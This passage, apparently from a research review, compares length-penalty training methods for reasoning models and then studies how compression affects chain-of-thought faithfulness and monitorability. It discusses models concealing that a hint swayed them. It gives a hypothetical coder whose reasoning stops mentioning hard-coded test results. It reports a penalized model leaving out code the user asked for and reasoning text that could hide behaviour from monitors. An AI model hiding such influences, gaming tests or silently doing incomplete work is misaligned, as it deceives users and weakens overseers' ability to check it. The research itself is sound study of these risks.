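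On the distilled 1.5B model, SWAP shortened outputs by 64.3% and raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.7 percentage points. The experiments also included versions of SWAP with parts removed or changed.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Penalty on the whole answer, no step rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
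| Step rewards, penalty spread evenly | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Of the 5.7-point accuracy gain, 4.8 points appeared without any length penalty. Directing the penalty at low-gain steps saved another 25% of the tokens compared with spreading it evenly, with the same average accuracy. SWAP is therefore good evidence that a penalty can remove more text at the same accuracy if it targets low-gain steps.

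However, the measure can miss useful checking. A check that confirms a right answer adds almost nothing to that answer's probability, so it gets one of the highest penalties. A check that repairs a mistake is penalized less. If an error lowers q from −0.5 to −1.8 and a check brings it back to −0.5, the gain of 1.3 spares the check most of the penalty. But the check gets no reward for progress, because −0.5 is not a new high.

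A model can't predict which checks will find a mistake. Suppose its first attempt is right 90 times in 100, and checking fixes 5 of the 10 errors, raising accuracy to 95%. SWAP's step penalties apply only to the 95 correct answers, and in 90 of those the check changed nothing, so nearly all the checks it scores would seem unnecessary. The reward for correctness favors checking, since rollouts without a check fail more often, so the outcome depends on the weight on the step rewards. Accuracy on AIME fell sharply when that weight was above about 0.4 (the main experiments used 0.3).

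Li, Li and colleagues show that steps with positive gains became more common after training. The reward encourages such steps, so their increase doesn't establish that useful checks survived. Researchers could count useful checks with a labelling scheme like the one in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which separates checks that find and correct an error from those that only confirm a result. Corrections can be valuable. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), an automatic checker looked for errors during reasoning, and intervening when it found one corrected 21 to 51% of the wrong answers it had flagged. The checker was separate from the model, so these figures don't measure how often a model corrects its own mistakes.

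### Can the designs be compared?

Three of the methods have results for the same starting model, the distilled Qwen 1.5B, on the same three benchmarks. The CEEH figures are for the version that did best on AIME.

| Method | AIME 2024 before | After | AIME 2025 before | After | AMC 2023 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEASH | 31.4%, 16,722 | 30.4%, 6,779 | 23.1%, 16,562 | 24.6%, 6,126 | 63.3%, 11,103 | 66.4%, 4,230 |
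| CEEH | 27.7%, 12,164 | 29.8%, 7,713 | 21.7%, 11,981 | 24.0%, 7,350 | 65.5%, 8,127 | 72.3%, 4,044 |
| SWAP | 26.7%, 12,571 | 33.9%, 4,915 | 23.5%, 12,247 | 23.3%, 4,627 | 70.0%, 7,722 | 78.3%, 2,645 |

SWAP has the shortest outputs on all three benchmarks and the highest accuracy on two. But AMC accuracy in the "before" columns differs by almost 7 points between papers, even though those columns describe the same untrained model. The gap is larger for the 7B model, which scored 65.5% on OlympiadBench before training in Luo and colleagues' tests and 53.6% in the SWAP team's.

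The training data differed too. LEASH used about 3,900 problems, CEEH 5,000 and SWAP 40,000. None of the three papers reports the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO without length control on the same data, so ordinary learning may account for some of the gains. The Short-RL and GRPO-λ papers include this control. The GRPO-λ experiments used a different model, Qwen3-8B, but Short-RL's mathematics results in the first table come from the DeepScaleR recipe, which starts from the same distilled 1.5B model. Short-RL scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.2% on AMC 2023, against 26.7% and 59.0% without a penalty. Its paper gives no scores from before training and no AIME 2025 results, so a full comparison with the other three isn't possible. Ranking all five would require one team to train them on the same data and match their output lengths.

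What each design requires is clearer.

| Design | Needs an answer checker | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Short-RL | Yes | A length tolerance and a running record of accuracy |
| GRPO-λ | Yes | Enough rollouts to estimate difficulty, and a share of problems to penalize |
| LEASH | Yes | A length target |
| Training on easy problems | Yes | A length limit, and several attempts at each problem beforehand |
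| CEEH | Yes | An accuracy history and a shortest correct answer for each question |
| SWAP | Yes | The text of the correct answer, and up to 26 probability calculations per rollout |

CEEH has to see each question several times, because its history is of little use after one visit. SWAP's calculations process existing text, which takes less compute than generating new text, but they still add compute to every rollout.

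### What could work without an answer checker?

All these designs require a way to tell which answers are correct, and open-ended requests usually don't have one. Yuan and colleagues warn that Short-RL may not suit creative writing or dialogue, where there may be no shortest successful answer and favoring brevity could reduce stylistic variety. They also note that if the checker is unreliable, the penalty would be applied to incorrect answers.

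The simplest design to reuse is a length limit that penalizes reasoning above it and gives no bonus below it. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) argues for this design in a system that generates search queries. In that system, short reasoning may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Rewarding an exact length would encourage the model to repeat itself to reach the target. The report recommends combining the upper limit with a test of the query's quality, because without that test, the model eventually stopped basing its queries on the input under continued length pressure.

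Rewarding a minimum length is riskier. According to *LenGuard-GPC* (2026), a flat bonus for passing a threshold can lead a model to write just enough to reach it, so the method raises the bonus in stages and then holds it constant. The staged bonus may suit spatial reasoning, the task it was designed for, but for general requests it would encourage padding when one sentence is enough, as with REFA's token budget.

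A length penalty could multiply a quality score instead of depending on whether the answer is correct. Li, Lou and colleagues propose this partly because rules based on right and wrong answers don't extend naturally to the continuous scores of a reward model. Suppose a long answer loses 20% of its score. A good answer falls from 0.9 to 0.72, but a poor one falls from 0.1 to 0.08, so a poor answer gains little by being short. A fixed deduction of 0.2 would give both the same incentive to shorten. The scores have to be positive, since multiplying −1 by 0.8 would raise it to −0.8 and reward the longer answer.

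A multiplicative penalty still allows a short, slightly worse answer to beat a complete one. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a paper on open-ended training, states a stricter principle in its title. If quality alone determines whether training reinforces an answer, and length affects only how strongly, then training can't discourage a better-than-average answer just because it is long.

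Both approaches depend on the quality score, which may favour long answers, or short ones, as Fein and colleagues found with some newer reward models. Grading against specific criteria could help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, response length stayed within a narrow range when the reward combined a grade for the reasoning with a length penalty. Those tasks had correct answers, so this isn't a full test of open-ended use.

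For open-ended requests, a developer could list what each one requires and apply the length penalty only to answers that include every item. A terse answer that omitted something would then gain nothing from being short. The developer could also adapt SWAP by removing one passage at a time and checking whether the answer still includes every item. Both methods would need good lists for many prompts, and a passage that matters for a reason nobody listed would still look like padding.

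## Can shortening do harm when accuracy holds?

Shortening can probably do harm even when accuracy holds, but the measured harm is modest, and one of the main tests suggests the opposite. A chain of thought helps a model reach its answer and lets people see how it got there. A length penalty that depends on correctness protects only the first use. Suppose a coding model notices that the tests check just three inputs, writes that it will hard-code those three results, and does so. If training removes that statement from the reasoning, the code still passes the tests, but a reader no longer learns that the results are hard-coded.

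Faithfulness is the extent to which the reasoning text reflects what drove the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader, human or machine, can detect relevant behaviour from the text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, treat monitorability as the weaker requirement, because reasoning that omits some influences can still give a monitor useful evidence. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a third property, verifiability, which is whether a reader can check each step independently.

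### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers can't read a model's real reasons directly, so they infer them from its behaviour. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited chains of thought, for example by adding mistakes, and checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others. A penalty that removed only text that didn't affect the answer wouldn't make the remaining text less faithful.

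A more common test is whether a model's response discloses that a hint changed its answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. One question asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. A model correctly chose Mississippian, but switched to Hohokam when the prompt added that a Stanford professor favored that answer. A response is faithful if it states that Mississippian seemed to fit best and that the professor's view changed the answer, and unfaithful if it only argues that the Hohokam built temple mounds.

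DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. But the rate depends heavily on the type of hint. When a black square marked the suggested answer, R1 described its influence 25% of the time, and when the user just asked "Are you sure?", no model did well. A change in the rate for one type of hint may therefore not carry over to others.

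### Do length penalties make models hide their use of hints?

Arora and Zanette ran a version of the professor test on their own models. The score for mentioning the hint fell from 0.622 before training to 0.583 with α at 0.05, and was 0.480 at 0.1, 0.518 at 0.2 and 0.515 at 0.4. All of these scores were still well above the 0.301 of a model without reasoning training.

In early 2026, two researchers reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems using Arora and Zanette's reward at several penalty strengths, including a control with no penalty, then tested the models on 5,000 MMLU questions with several kinds of hint. Among answers that switched to the hinted option, the share that mentioned relying on the hint rose as the penalty got stronger and as training went on. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B and in the 7B models that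 Arora and Zanette had trained.

The two teams disagree mainly because they counted different things. Arora and Zanette searched the text for keywords such as "professor". The later pair used a judge model to check whether the reasoning presented the hint as a basis for the answer, which is a stricter test and closer to what faithfulness means. If a model writes "The professor says B, but I should work it out myself" and then chooses B, its reasoning passes the keyword search but fails the stricter test. When the later pair used the keyword search and put the hint in the right place in the prompt, they roughly reproduced the original scores on all but one of the models. So the penalty may have made models mention hints less often in passing while making them more open about the hints they followed.

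Anthropic found that unfaithful chains of thought were, on average, substantially longer than faithful ones. Question difficulty could explain some of this correlation, because faithfulness was also lower on harder questions, which tend to get longer reasoning. The correlation doesn't show how training a model to write less affects faithfulness.

The pair therefore checked whether the penalized model was just producing more of the short, faithful responses that the original already wrote. They took the original model's faithfulness at each length and calculated what its overall rate would be with the penalized model's mix of lengths. Suppose, as an invented example, that the original model is faithful in 60% of short responses and 40% of long ones, and training raises the share of short responses from 30% to 80%. The change in length alone would raise faithfulness from 46% to 56%. If the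 trained model reaches 70%, the change in length leaves 14 of the 24 points gained unexplained. In the real experiment, it left about 59% of the gain unexplained for the most strongly penalized model.

They couldn't find the cause of the remaining increase. One suggestion was that a model alternating between the right answer and the hinted one can choose between them only by mentioning the hint, but they didn't establish this.

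In a second test, the researchers asked the models directly whether the hint had been a significant input. They also asked a negated version of the question, so that a model that tends to answer "yes" wouldn't look honest. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely to admit using it, even when it was reading reasoning written by the unpenalized model.

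These results come from small models, and the strongest training cut output to about 15% of its original length. Faithfulness could still fall with further shortening, because it peaked at an intermediate length in every version of Qwen3-4B. The test also covers only answers that switched to the hint. If the penalty changes which questions a model switches on, the rates before and after training come from different sets of questions. The evidence that accuracy held is also thin, because the pair ran each version only once on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. That would rule out a collapse but not a loss of several points.

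The results fit with a finding from ordinary reinforcement learning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer outputs in training may reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improves performance, so more reasoning text is not reliably more informative to a reader.

### Shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention

The same pair found clearer harm on tasks that require tedious work. They gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake and asked it to count the mistakes. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time, compared with 84% after training with α at 0.4. In half of its failures, the trained model looked at whole paragraphs instead and reported no mistakes. The difference in accuracy is only suggestive, because the test used a single text and 100 attempts per model, but the outputs show that the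 model chose the quicker strategy at the start.

In a programming test, the model had to move one method out of a class and return the complete code. The most heavily penalized version moved the method correctly, but on two tasks it often left out the rest of the class after the point where the method had been. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later method also needed editing, the model included the later methods and its score fully recovered.

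They regard this as mild laziness, since the model made every change that required thought. But the user had asked for the full, working code, and a class without half its methods won't work, so this is overcorrection by the definition used here. It is also a monitorability problem, because a judge model that read only the reasoning couldn't tell when the code would be incomplete. A model can become more open about hints without its reasoning showing that it is about to leave something out.

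General conversation showed no such effect. A judge model compared answers from the penalized model and the control on 100 requests from real users, and found similar rates of confident false statements, confusion, rude tone, and too little or too much information. With so few requests, the comparison could have missed a small increase in factual errors. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, refusals became shorter and included fewer explanations in all three models tested, while the overall refusal rate barely changed. Someone with a legitimate reason for asking would learn less about why the model refused.

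A model's stated confidence can also become less reliable. In an experiment by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, the penalized model expressed more confidence while its accuracy on open-ended questions fell.

### What compression did to monitorability

Anwar and colleagues measured monitorability more directly, in a much larger model. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on graduate-level science questions with a penalty adapted from Li, Duo and colleagues. The length term applied only when all eight responses to a question were correct:

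$$r_i = c_i - g \cdot \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\mathrm{med}}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\mathrm{med}}}\right)$$

Here c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and g is 1 if the whole group is correct and 0 otherwise. If the median length is 400 tokens and the maximum is 800, a response of 400 tokens or fewer earns 1, one of 600 earns 0.5 and one of 800 earns 0. The median falls as responses get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them continues as long as their lengths differ.

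A judge model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two, so a legibility of 4 and a coverage of 2.25 give a score of 3. The table lists median reasoning length in tokens, monitorability score and accuracy. The last row describes a later stage of training. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

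| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 881, 3.79, 50.4% | 258, 3.96, 78.6% | 2,646, 3.87, 77.9% |
| After 100 steps | 367, 3.62, 46.5% | 115, 3.91, 76.7% | 1,583, 3.73, 60.8% |
| After 200 steps | 261, 3.48, 44.3% | 89, 3.87, 75.5% | 1,255, 3.63, 58.8% |
| After 200 steps and recovery training | 384, 3.66, 46.6% | 119, 3.91, 76.7% | 1,637, 3.69, 64.2% |

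Monitorability fell on all three benchmarks, by 0.09 to 0.31 points. Coverage, which fell from 3.67 to 3.24 on GPQA Diamond, dropped more than the combined score, so most of the decline came from missing reasoning rather than hard-to-read text.

Accuracy didn't hold, though the paper calls the effect on performance slight. The model lost 19 points on AIME, even though the penalty never applied to a group with a wrong answer and the training contained no AIME problems. Some of the decline in monitorability may therefore reflect the same problem as the decline in accuracy, since a model that guesses more often writes less of the reasoning behind its answers. Accuracy held best on MMLU-Pro, where it fell by 3 points and monitorability hardly changed.

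The score also reflects a judge's opinion of the text rather than whether a monitor caught anything. Anwar and colleagues separately measured whether the reasoning affected the answer. They cut each chain at every eighth sentence, had the model continue from each cut 32 times, and noted how often it reached the original answer. They called a passage consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability of reaching that answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, compression cut the average chain from 71 sentences to 24, but the share of chains with at least one consequential passage fell only from 41.9% to 37.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the reasoning that compression removed probably had little influence on the model's answers.

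In a less reassuring result from the same paper, the original model followed prompted rules about how to write its reasoning 3.2% of the time, while the version compressed for 200 steps followed them 9.1% of the time. Shorter text gives fewer chances to break a rule, but the compressed model's rate was still 6.1% after a rough adjustment for length. A model with more control over its reasoning text could more easily keep something out of it.

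### Can later training restore what was lost?

Anwar and colleagues then trained the compressed models to make their reasoning more informative, with no reward for correct answers and no feedback from a monitor. For each question x, the model writes n chains of thought z, each followed by an output o. The reward for one of them is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

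The reward compares how probable an output is after its own chain of reasoning with its average probability after all the chains. Suppose an answer of one token has probability 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.10. If the answer has probability 0.9 after all four, the reward is zero, because its own chain predicts it no better than the others do. A second term limits how much the outputs that follow a given chain can change, which discourages the model from giving its words a private meaning.

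On GPQA Diamond, this training recovered 56% of the monitorability lost over 200 steps and kept 80% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro it recovered 42% and kept 82% of the savings, and on AIME it recovered 24% and kept 73%.

Stopping the compression earlier would have done about as well. After 100 steps, the model's reasoning was nearly the same length as the recovered model's on every benchmark. Its monitorability was slightly lower on GPQA Diamond, the same on MMLU-Pro and slightly higher on AIME. The recovered model's only clear advantage was 3 points of accuracy on AIME. The recovery itself is also uncertain. In the paper's comparison with a simpler version of its method, the recovered model scores 3.47 on GPQA Diamond, just below the 3.48 from before recovery. The two sets of scores may come from different rounds of judging, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

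### Training for brevity and asking for it

All of these effects come from training, and asking an unchanged model to be brief could have different effects. Some models barely respond to such requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 couldn't control the length of its own reasoning. The Qwen3 model that Min and colleagues tested did respond to a word budget, but it lost 27 points of accuracy, so any change in its faithfulness would have been hard to separate from the damage to its reasoning. A fair comparison would give the planted-hint test to two versions of one model, one trained to be brief and one only asked to be, with outputs of equal length and accuracy.

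But an instruction can undo some of the effect of training. When the two researchers told their penalized model to work through the spelling task step by step, it went back to checking every word.
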